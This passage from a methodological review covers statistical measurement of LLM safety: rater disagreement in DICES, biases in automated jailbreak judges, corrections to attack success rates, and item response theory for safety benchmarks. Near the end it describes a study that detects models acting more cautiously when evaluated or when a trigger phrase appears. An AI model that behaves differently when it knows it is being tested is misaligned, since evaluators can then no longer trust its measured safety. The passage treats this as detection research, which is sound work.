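The lynching example depends on the last term. A rater intercept moves all of one person's labels in the same direction, so it can describe a strict rater but not someone who sees a threat in one conversation and nothing wrong in the next. If the opinion view is right, the majority label depends on who is on the panel. With equal numbers of Black and White raters, about 53% would call the reply unsafe, and with four White raters for every Black rater, about 43% would.

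However, a single conversation is weak evidence for the opinion view. If the two groups didn't differ, a gap this large would still arise by chance in about 2% of conversations. The same panel rated 350 conversations, so about seven would be expected to show such a gap by chance.

Whether disagreement is error probably depends on the question. A rater can be wrong about whether a set of instructions would produce a working poison, but there may be no right answer about whether a joke is demeaning. Raters can also misunderstand the task. In DICES they are supposed to judge the chatbot's response, so a polite refusal of a vile request is safe, but a rater may mark it unsafe because the request was vile. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the policy that each DICES rater seems to follow, in order to find such misunderstandings and ambiguities in the official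 policy. Asking the same rater twice wouldn't show whether they had misunderstood the task or held a different view, since they would give the same answer again either way.

Homan and colleagues already treated disagreement partly as error when they prepared their data. They removed 31 raters as unreliable, and one warning sign was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters, which is evidence of carelessness only if disagreement is error. They inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. They also combined each rater's answers to 16 or more safety questions into one label, which is "unsafe" if any single answer is, so occasional mistakes are magnified. A rater who wrongly ticks "unsafe" on 2% of questions, independently, would mark a harmless conversation unsafe 28% of the time with 16 questions and 40% of the time with 25.

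### What the DICES analyses found

The combined dataset has 101,286 annotations of 1,340 adversarial conversations. In their 2024 paper, Homan and colleagues fitted a series of Bayesian multilevel models to it. All of them have random intercepts for raters and conversations. A second series covers only the conversations whose severity an expert had rated. The score in this table measures how well each model predicts annotations, and higher (closer to zero) is better:

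| Data | Terms added to the two random intercepts | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | −56,411.5 |
| All | Ethnicity, gender, age, education, collection phase | −47,374.0 |
| All | The same, with ethnicity interacting with the others | −47,348.6 |
| With severity | Demographics and severity | −26,553.5 |
| With severity | The same, with ethnicity interactions | −26,547.6 |
| With severity | Demographics, and each rater's own response to severity | −26,514.2 |
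| With severity | Ethnicity interactions, and each rater's own response to severity | −26,510.0 |

The jump of about 9,000 after the first row is probably an artefact, not evidence that demographics greatly improve the model. The score is a sum over annotations, and 44 raters didn't report their ethnicity, so the software probably dropped their annotations from every model that includes ethnicity. A rater intercept already covers anything constant about a rater, including ethnicity, so adding ethnicity can't improve predictions for the same raters by much.

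Adding the interactions improved the score by 25 points in the full data, and Homan and colleagues describe the models with and without them as roughly equal in predictive power. In the severity data, the interactions added 4 to 6 points, while letting each rater respond differently to severity added 38 or 39. Raters evidently differ in how they react to content, and most of that difference is between individuals rather than the demographic groups in the model.

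These are some of the estimated effects in the full data. Positive numbers mean more "unsafe" labels:

| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Older raters (linear trend, White raters) | −0.43 | −0.60 to −0.26 |
| East Asian women, beyond the separate effects of ethnicity and gender | −0.78 | −1.46 to −0.13 |
| South Asian women, likewise | 0.50 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| East Asian raters in phase 2, beyond the separate effects | 0.78 | 0.12 to 1.48 |
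| Black raters in phase 2, likewise | 0.72 | 0.40 to 1.04 |

The scale is a probit, which works much like a logit. A shift of −0.78 would lower a 40% chance of an "unsafe" label to about 15%, so these effects are large if they are real. The intervals for the age trend and the effect for East Asian women exclude zero, but the interval for the effect for South Asian women, which the paper's abstract also highlights, includes it. The paper also estimates that Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, or no difference. Only 10 raters were Indigenous. The intervals are wide despite 100,000 annotations because the rater intercept makes their width depend largely on the number of raters, as it should.

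The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret because the differences between groups change from phase to phase. Phases 1 and 2 used the same 990 conversations with mostly different raters, so a stable effect of ethnicity should be about the same in both. When the coefficients are added up, East Asian women differed from White women by −0.79 in phase 1, −0.01 in phase 2 and −0.18 in phase 3. Black men differed from White men by −0.19, 0.53 and 0.34. These differences may be due more to the particular people hired in each phase, or to how the phase was run, than to the groups.

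Other work on the same data also finds small group effects. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) examined whether ratings of bias in each conversation form two separate peaks, and how much of this polarisation is associated with group membership. Most DICES conversations weren't polarised. On an index from −1 to 1, no significant group effect was larger than 0.133 in size, and the effect for Black raters was negative in the phase 3 data and positive in the rest. (The paper's formula contradicts its verbal explanation of the sign, so only the sizes and the reversal are informative.) *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also describes the demographic signal in DICES as weak, although agreement between raters was only 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

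Small average effects could hide larger ones. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that if men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, pooling the comments cancels the two disagreements. The models of Homan and colleagues have this weakness. They let ethnicity interact with gender, age and phase, but not with the individual conversation, so they can't represent the pattern in the lynching example. Few other studies can help. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviewed safety datasets and found only one paper that had used a method such as multilevel regression to study how culture affects disagreement.

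*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 ratings of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images from people in 30 demographic groups, and the reliability of these ratings was also 0.24. Low agreement isn't inevitable in safety ratings, though. On a dataset of the same kind, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that on average 4.09 of 5 expert raters gave the same rating. Supporters of the error view can attribute the experts' agreement to their making fewer mistakes, while supporters of the opinion view can attribute it to their learning a common policy, which removes the disagreement without showing who was right.

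For a red team with three raters, whether disagreement is error mostly affects what the team should claim. Three raters are too few to estimate group effects; Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that about 20 raters per item are enough. The team can still keep the individual labels, say who the raters were, and report how many successes were unanimous.

### How a judge's errors change the success rate

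Most red teams replace people with an automated judge, which makes the error view more natural, since few people would defend a program's verdict as a sincere difference of opinion. Suppose that a share *a* of responses are true successes by the red team's own criterion. The judge flags some of them, and the share it flags is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags a share of the remaining responses, its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two kinds of flagged response gives:

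**expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)**

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a difference between two models that are equally vulnerable. Both systems in their example fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each of them. Yet the expected success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The error rates that produce these figures are:

| System | True rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
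|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Other | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |

The judge flags the first system's output more readily, so it catches more real successes there but also raises more false alarms. Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts missed successes and false alarms together.

If the judge had the same error rates on both models, the expected difference in ASR would be (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. The judge would therefore shrink the difference without reversing it, as long as it flags a larger share of real successes than of failures. But equal error rates are hard to guarantee. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful output, a mistake they rarely made on other models. Error rates also differ between attacks, so a judge can reverse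 the order of two attacks, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out.

False positives matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose A and B both truly fail on 5% of responses, and a judge detects 90% of the failures on each. The judge would produce the running example's rates of 12% and 9% if its false positive rates were only 7.9% on A and 4.7% on B. A gap of about 3 points in false positive rates could therefore explain the whole measured difference between the models.

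### Why one judge's bias is not a variance component

A hierarchical model can't detect this problem if the table has only one judge, because it estimates rater variance by comparing judges. The judge's overall severity adds the same amount to every label and becomes part of the average, while any extra severity towards model A becomes part of A's model effect. The output then shows no rater variance, which a careless reader could mistake for perfect reliability.

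The missing term can be large. In the running example, the model-by-rater variance is 0.0003, and using three raters reduces its contribution to the difference. If the red team had used only one rater from the same population, that rater's bias in the comparison would have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, nearly as large as the 3-point difference.

Adding a second judge makes it possible to estimate the variance, but this variance measures only how much the judges differ from each other. If both are equally biased against model A, the estimate is zero. Measuring how far the judges are from the truth requires a label from outside the group.

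### Estimating judge bias and model quality together

The UK AI Security Institute's framework builds in such labels. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a single regression to scores from people and from judges, which they call autograders. Their examples use scores from 1 to 10, so the regression predicts a position on a continuous scale and estimates the cutpoints that divide it into ten grades. For a judge and a person who both grade two models, the position is:

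**position = average + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect**

The grader effect shows whether the judge is harsher than the person, and the model effect compares the two models after allowing for this difference. The last term can reveal self-preference, where a judge favours output from the language model it is based on. With more graders, Dubois and colleagues draw each grader's effect from a distribution for its type, human or automated. The analyst can then compare the averages of the two types and spot unusual graders.

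The framework also helps to explain low agreement, because it can separate differences in graders' severity from differences in how they rank answers. An ordinary agreement statistic can't make that distinction. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which means agreement was worse than chance. Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's estimated severity, simulated the scores again, and obtained a much higher alpha. The graders had ranked the answers similarly but differed in how generously they scored them.

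All of their data are simulated, so the examples show that the method recovers patterns the researchers put into the data. The UK AI Security Institute's own summary of the work, *LLM judges on trial*, recommends checking a grader's reliability for the specific task, which the simulations can't do for red-teaming.

The simplest version also assumes that judges differ only in how harsh they are. A grader effect moves every score up or down, so a harsh judge has a higher TPR and a higher FPR than a lenient one. A less accurate judge misses more real successes and raises more false alarms, which a single shift can't produce. The red team can model this kind of judge by letting the grader's effect depend on whether people judged the attack a success.

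### Scoring instructions, order and batches

The regression assigns each judge a single bias, but a judge's scores also depend on how the red team uses it. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) identifies biases from the order of items in a scoring guide, the score labels, and the score attached to a reference answer.

The guide itself can have a much larger effect. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, collected 580,608 scores from four open models that judged treatment advice for 16 invented diabetes patients, with and without a guide written for each patient. Without the guide, the average score on each of the seven questions was between 74 and 78 out of 100. The guide lowered the averages by 7.69 to 49.64 points and multiplied the gap between better-informed and worse-informed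 advice by 1.76 to 5.10. Changing the judge could move the score by about 13 points, nearly as much as the difference between the two kinds of advice. Part of the guide's effect may come from having judges mark each element separately.

Judging many items in one conversation makes the labels depend on one another. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. The other two judges showed a similar contrast. Each judge was also stricter in some batches than in others, with between-batch variances on the logit scale of 0.446 for Gemini, 1.173 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.418 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

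Even the smaller variances could distort a comparison between two models. If a red team had Gemini judge all of model A's responses in one batch and all of model B's in another, the odds of success would typically differ by a factor of about 2.6 because of the batches alone, enough to turn a 10% success rate into 22%. Putting both models' responses into every batch in random order removes most of this problem, and judging each response in a separate conversation avoids shared batches.

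Li and Ding also argue that averaging the labels can mislead even after shuffling. They simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality on the logit scale, but with much more variation in one group. A test based on simple averages found a significant difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. A standard test from the mixed model found one in 3.8% to 5.5% of simulations. Whether the simple test was wrong depends on the estimand, because the two groups do have different average acceptance rates, since converting logits to probabilities is not linear. For a red team that wants the ordinary ASR, which is an average of probabilities, the difference is real.

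### How well jailbreak judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled responses. Five used the same language model, so differences among them came from their instructions and procedures. The most accurate judge was JADES, which divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in one dataset and 95.2% of 330 in another, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The 400-response dataset came from the developers of JADES, but JADES also did best on the other one.

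JailbreakBench, which uses one overall verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5% on the second dataset. Its published precision and F1 score imply that it counted about 30 false successes and missed about 18 of the 73 real ones. It would therefore have reported a success rate of about 26%, when people found 22%. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled in the total, but they may balance differently on another model.

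Other judges are far less even. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a dedicated safety classifier and three general language models. The classifier caught 97.4% of real successes, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real successes, so it would overstate the number of successes by about 17%. The language models caught between 6% and 65% of real successes. On the same responses, one judge could report more than ten times as many successes as another.

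*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges are only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. It compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open models. In a version of the data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. For example, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

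The way the responses were selected limits how far this result generalizes. People labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongReject, had already flagged as harmful, and they found 1,437 of them harmful. This leaves out the many plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The test therefore shows that judges do badly on responses that StrongReject wrongly flagged, but it can't show how often they miss attacks that succeeded. The selection largely explains why the result differs from Mu's figures of around 90%.

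### Two or three related judges

A red team that uses several judges has to decide whether to treat them as fixed or random effects. The case for random effects is the same as for prompts. Readers who learn that model B is safer than model A expect this to hold under any competent judge, but with fixed effects the error bar leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of judges.

Two or three judges, however, are too few to estimate a variance well. With two, the 95% interval runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate, so the result will depend almost entirely on the prior. Judges that share a language model, training data or instructions also violate exchangeability, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

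*A Coin Flip for Safety* has evidence that judges share errors. Three of its judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors were independent, their accuracy on those responses would have matched their overall accuracy. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, and averaging their scores didn't help. Some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make every judge look wrong, but that seems unlikely to account for all of them.

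Mistakes that judges share make the random-effects interval too narrow, whereas the usual complaint is that it is too wide. Suppose three judges have a common bias in the comparison of A and B with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each adds its own bias with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judges' disagreement reflects only their individual biases, so the estimated standard error from the choice of judges would be about 0.6 points instead of 2.1.

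It seems better to treat two or three related judges as fixed, report the result for each, and limit the claim to those judges. Baek and colleagues also treated their four judges as fixed. Random effects become more useful when a laboratory has many judges built on different models, or can take a variance from earlier comparisons with people.

### What a human-labelled subsample can correct

People can label a small part of the data to estimate the judge's error rates. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the true success rate:

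**a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)**

If the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 5% on both models, correcting the reported rates of 12% and 9% gives 8.2% and 4.7%. The red team should estimate the error rates separately for each model and attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. Gao recommends correcting for precision too. This removes false alarms but ignores missed successes. One judge in Gao's study caught only 6% of real successes, so its corrected rate would still be far too low. The full correction also divides by the share of real successes that the judge caught.

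People therefore have to read some responses that the judge didn't flag. Suppose a judge flags 90 of B's 1,000 responses. People check all 90 and confirm 60, then read a random 100 of the other 910 and find 2 missed successes. That rate implies about 18 missed successes among the 910, so the estimate is 78 successes, or 7.8%. Correcting for precision alone would have given 6.0%.

Scaling up only 2 missed successes by nine gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the red team did the same for A with similar results, the difference between the models would have a standard error of about 1.7 points from this step alone. When successes are rare, the red team should mostly read unflagged responses, preferably those the judge classified with the least confidence, and correct for having chosen them more often.

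The correction makes the judge agree with the people who supplied the labels, so it also reproduces their severity and misunderstandings. In one of Mu's datasets, three people labelled each response and had an alpha of 0.823, so the reference labels were fairly reliable. In DICES, where alpha was 0.24, the judge's error rates would depend heavily on whose labels the red team used. The team can calculate the error rates separately for each group of raters and check whether the corrected comparison between A and B changes. If it does, the report should give both results, because more labels from either group won't make the groups agree.

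## Whether models can be placed on one scale of safety

Once a laboratory has labels it trusts, it wants to measure how safe each model is. The ASR counts every prompt equally, although a prompt that every model resists doesn't help distinguish them. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, jointly estimates each test-taker's position on a hidden scale and the properties of each test item. In 2026, two groups applied it to large collections of safety benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers and prompts as the items. If this works, a laboratory could send models A and B a few dozen prompts each and place them on the same scale as nearly 200 others.

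### From the Rasch model to the two-parameter model

The simplest version is the Rasch model, the starting point of *Random Item IRT Models* (De Boeck, 2008):

**logit P(safe response) = θ − b**

θ is the model's position on the scale, which psychometricians call its ability, and b is the item's difficulty. A safe response counts as correct, so a difficult item is a prompt that draws unsafe responses from most models. Apart from the reversed sign, this is the earlier GLMM with only its model and prompt terms. Treating both the models and the prompts as random makes it a logistic GLMM with crossed random effects.

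Psychometricians usually treat people as random and items as fixed, whereas evaluators of language models usually treat the models as fixed and the prompts as random. De Boeck argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone building a bank of items for future test-takers should treat the test-takers as random. By the same reasoning, fixed models and random prompts suit a red team that is comparing two particular models.

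De Boeck's data came from 316 students who answered 24 questions about whether they would curse, scold or shout in frustrating situations. Properties of the questions, such as whether someone else was to blame, explained 87.5% of the variance in their difficulty. Yet leaving out a random term for the remaining variance cut the standard errors of the properties' effects from 0.12–0.15 to about 0.05. A red team that explains attack success by technique, with no random term for the prompt, would overstate the precision of its estimates in the same way.

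The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

**P(safe response) = σ(a(θ − b))**

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely, and a larger a makes the probability rise more steeply around that point. The analyst has to estimate both a and θ, which are multiplied together, so this is no longer a standard GLMM. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues note in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* that lmer, a popular program for mixed models, can't fit it.

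Discrimination is a restricted form of the interaction between model and prompt. A prompt with high discrimination separates the models strongly, but always in the order of their abilities. The equation can't describe a prompt that works only on models that are otherwise very safe, so one scale won't be enough if such prompts are common.

### Eight benchmarks and at least two abilities

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They collected one response per model and item, with the randomness of the output set to zero. A probability of 50% in their statistical model therefore means that about half of the language models with a given ability would respond safely to a given prompt, not that an attacker would succeed on half of repeated tries.

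They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every item, to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among the eight estimates.

| Number of factors | Share of the variance in abilities explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
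| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer three factors, the first of which they call refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the harmful requests and none on OR-Bench-Hard. If model A fails on 12% of attacks and model B on 9%, B may simply refuse more often, and the laboratory can't tell whether it does without also testing both on harmless requests.

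The second factor, truthfulness, had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). It combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, although Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests. The third factor, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching strings of text, so this factor may partly reflect how they are scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the factor names summarise the pattern and aren't validated concepts.

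Every method rejected a single dimension, but the methods disagreed on how many were needed. Two criteria favoured three factors, and another favoured two. For a statistical model fitted directly to the individual items, one criterion again chose two dimensions, while predictions for held-out models kept improving slightly up to four, the most tried.

The negative correlations are a problem for averaging safety scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 well-chosen items to predict models' ranks on the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The predicted and actual ranks correlated at 0.79, and the correlation rose to 0.96 when the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging. The reversed average is a coherent scale, but it scores models higher for refusing harmless requests, which few laboratories would want to call safety.

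### One benchmark, several behaviours

Analysing each benchmark separately may not be enough, because a single benchmark can also mix different behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public collection of results. On three of the four relevant datasets, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%.

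They fitted several IRT models to results from 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items and compared how well each predicted responses that they had held out. The best model with a single scale gave the actual response a typical probability of 72%. A model with separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text gave it 77%. (These are geometric means, converted from the published log-loss.)

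Copyright items account for much of the advantage of two scales over one. Whether a model can recite a protected text depends on what it memorised, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. Once Stewart and colleagues removed these items, two scales did only slightly better than one (75.7% against 74.6%). A single scale is therefore a fair approximation for ranking models on direct and contextual requests alone, although the second scale helped in all five of their random splits of the data.

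Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, in which test-takers of equal ability but from different groups perform differently on an item. Thirteen items favoured one developer or the other when they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single ability, but only one did when they matched the models separately on each of the three types of request. A developer could therefore look unusually weak on certain prompts because the single score combined unlike behaviours. They caution that the narrower matching may also have hidden real differences between the developers.

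The argument for one scale is reasonable in tests of capability. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that language models share one basic training task, predicting text from the internet, and that this task may dominate their performance across tasks. The argument seems weaker for safety, because developers mostly teach models to refuse in later training, which differs between developers.

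A single scale does not fully describe even capability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found a strong general ability that grew with model size. The preferred structure also had a separate factor for each benchmark. Instruction-tuned models did better on the factor for an instruction-following test and worse on the factor for MuSR, a reasoning test. If later training can improve one capability and worsen another, it could do the same to two kinds of safety.

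### Choosing the most informative prompts

If a single scale describes a benchmark well enough, IRT can show which of its items are worth sending. Fisher information measures how much one response narrows down a model's ability. In the two-parameter model, it is:

**information = a² × P × (1 − P)**

A language model with θ = 1 responds safely half of the time to an item with a = 2 and b = 1, so the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0. A safer model with θ = 3 responds safely 98% of the time, and the information is only about 0.07. The red team would need about 14 such items to learn as much about the safer model as it learns about the other from one. If the responses are independent, the information from several items adds up, and the standard error of θ is roughly one over the square root of the total.

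Researchers first used this to shorten capability benchmarks. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025) reduced leaderboards to 1–3% of their items. Fluid Benchmarking (2025) added adaptive testing, which chooses different items for each model:

1. Start from an ability of 0, the assumed average.
2. Send the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
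3. Record whether the response is safe, and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They calibrated the items on some models, then checked whether a short test put ten other models in the same order as the full benchmark. The next table shows how many adaptive items were needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation from the same number of random items (the better of two ways of scoring them):

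| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

The savings range from 80% to 99.9% on the five benchmarks where the adaptive test reached 0.90. On HarmBench, random items did as well as the adaptive test. Spagliardi and colleagues think the models varied too little for the choice of items to matter. Another reason could be the mixture of copyright and refusal that Stewart and colleagues found in the same data, because a test designed for one scale may choose the wrong items when there are several.

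On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 after about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Only 29 models had SafetyBench results, so holding out ten left 19 for calibrating more than 11,000 items. Nineteen models are probably too few to tell which items are informative.

A rank correlation of 0.90 also leaves room for many errors in the order. If a short test swaps the first and second of ten models, the third and fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation is still 0.94. Such a test can separate very safe models from very unsafe ones, but it may not show which of two similar models, like A and B, is safer.

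Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured how closely a short test recovers a model's full score. With about ten adaptively chosen items, the error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4% to 21%. By 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks.

Adaptive testing may lose its advantage as more items are sent because the most informative ones run out, as Spagliardi and colleagues suggest for AIR-Bench. Another possible reason is that a random sample estimates the average score directly, so its error keeps falling as the sample grows. An adaptive test converts an ability estimate into a score, and sending more items doesn't remove the error from any misfit in the IRT model. Adaptive testing kept its advantage for longer on the average of all eight benchmarks,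 where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

The savings exclude calibration, which requires running the complete benchmark on many models. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the method for benchmarks that a laboratory will reuse often or that are expensive to run. A developer that checks every training checkpoint could benefit a lot. A red team that compares two models once, with new prompts, doesn't have the responses from many other models that it would need to calibrate those prompts.

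### Sixty-seven models above 95%

IRT may also seem to separate models whose scores are close to the maximum. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues note that models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look similarly safe but can differ by nearly five units of ability.

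Much of this extra resolution comes from the choice of units. The same two scores look far apart when expressed as attack success rates, 4.3% and 0.1%. The ability scale mostly stretches the top of the raw scale and leaves the order of the models nearly unchanged. On every benchmark, their order by ability had a correlation of at least 0.97 with their order by raw score.

Stretching magnifies chance differences along with real ones. If all 1,000 prompts had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, then without a prior, a model that failed once would be 1.6 units above a model that failed five times. Yet a difference of four failures could easily be luck. If the two models failed on entirely different prompts, the p-value would be 0.22.

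The prior also affects the ability estimates of the safest models. A model that never fails has no finite ability estimate in the two-parameter model alone, because a higher ability θ always fits its responses better. Spagliardi and colleagues get a finite estimate by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under this assumption, a model with no failures on 1,000 prompts of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 would get an estimate of 5.2. With a standard deviation of 2, the estimate would be 6.4.

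The assumed distribution also fits these models poorly. It implies that about 12% of models have an ability above 1.19, but at least 87% of the 77 tested models did. One unit therefore isn't one standard deviation among the tested models, and "nearly five units" has no simple meaning outside this analysis.

The models at the two ends of the range probably differ. In the simplified case with the original prior, the standard error is about 0.15 for a model with 43 failures and 0.4 for a model with one, so the gap between them is much larger than chance would explain. But the positions of models with few failures depend on a few prompts and on the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues give the formula for the standard error but don't report its values for these 67 models. Laboratories that want to rank the safest models need harder prompts, because no statistical model can recover differences that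 the test hardly measured.

### Near-copies among the prompts

Fisher information can be summed across prompts only if a model's responses are independent given its ability, an assumption psychometricians call local independence. Responses to prompts from the same family often violate it, because a model that fails on one of these prompts is likely to fail on the others, whatever its general level of safety.

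Ten copies of the item with a = 2 and b = 1 appear to give a total information of 10 for a model with θ = 1, which means a standard error of about 0.3. If the copies always succeed or fail together, the true information is 1 and the standard error is 1. An adaptive test makes this worse because all ten copies have the same high information, so after sending one, it will tend to send another.

The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used include AdvBench, where Golchin and Wetter found many near-copies. On capability benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found leftover dependence between items under all six structures they tested. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which uses IRT to choose criteria for grading open-ended answers, names a standard check for local dependence but does not carry it out. A red team could reduce this dependence by allowing an adaptive test only one prompt per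 scenario.

### Few models and many relatives

Discrimination estimates are unstable in safety benchmarks because there are thousands of prompts and at most a couple of hundred models. Exams often have thousands of candidates and perhaps fifty questions. With few models, it can happen by luck that every model above some ability resists a prompt and every model below it fails, in which case the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

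Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their models into two random halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half, then estimated the same items' discriminations in the other half. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Chance tends to inflate the highest estimates, just as the worst of 20 scenarios usually looks worse than it is.

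Regularisation, which adds priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised retention to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This is a large improvement, but the remaining error still matters because information depends on the square of the discrimination. At its most informative point, an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has 46% of the expected information, and one that keeps 28% has 8%. An evaluator who trusts the fitted values will overestimate the precision of a short test.

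The Rasch model avoids the problem by giving every item the same discrimination. It scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks under one criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it because the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. Some of that variation must be noise, as their own split shows, so a laboratory with few models might do better with the Rasch model.

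Both groups also treat the language models as random draws from a population. This is sensible for calibrating items that future models will face, but the models are hardly exchangeable. Of the 192 models in the larger study, 36 came from Alibaba, and five developers supplied more than half. Several are versions of the same model, and some were built by one company on another's model. Treating related models as independent draws is another form of pseudoreplication, and Hardy and colleagues point out that it also biases results towards the largest families.

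The loss of precision can be large. Suppose that two models' results on a prompt had a correlation of 0.5 if the models came from the same developer and zero otherwise. The 192 models would then estimate the prompt's average success rate about as precisely as 24 independent models. The 0.5 is invented, but an analyst could estimate the actual correlation by adding a developer effect to the IRT model. Hardy and colleagues included a similar effect for each model's submitter.

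The mixture of models affects both the meaning and the precision of the scale. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe a prompt only in relation to the models tested. A prompt that separates Alibaba's models from everyone else's could have a high discrimination estimate in one study and a low one in another. Partial pooling will also pull an unusually unsafe model towards the average when the test is short, because the prior treats a new model as a typical member of the group.

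### Unexpected patterns of answers

IRT also predicts which items a language model with a given ability should pass. Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely the model's actual pattern of passes and failures is under those predictions. A student who solves the hardest problems but misses the easiest may have copied some answers, and a language model with a similar pattern may be behaving differently in different parts of the test.

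Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect models that act more safely when they know they are being evaluated. They told models to be as cautious as possible on 196 HarmBench items, using about 30 runs for each of three kinds of instruction. They set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
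| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
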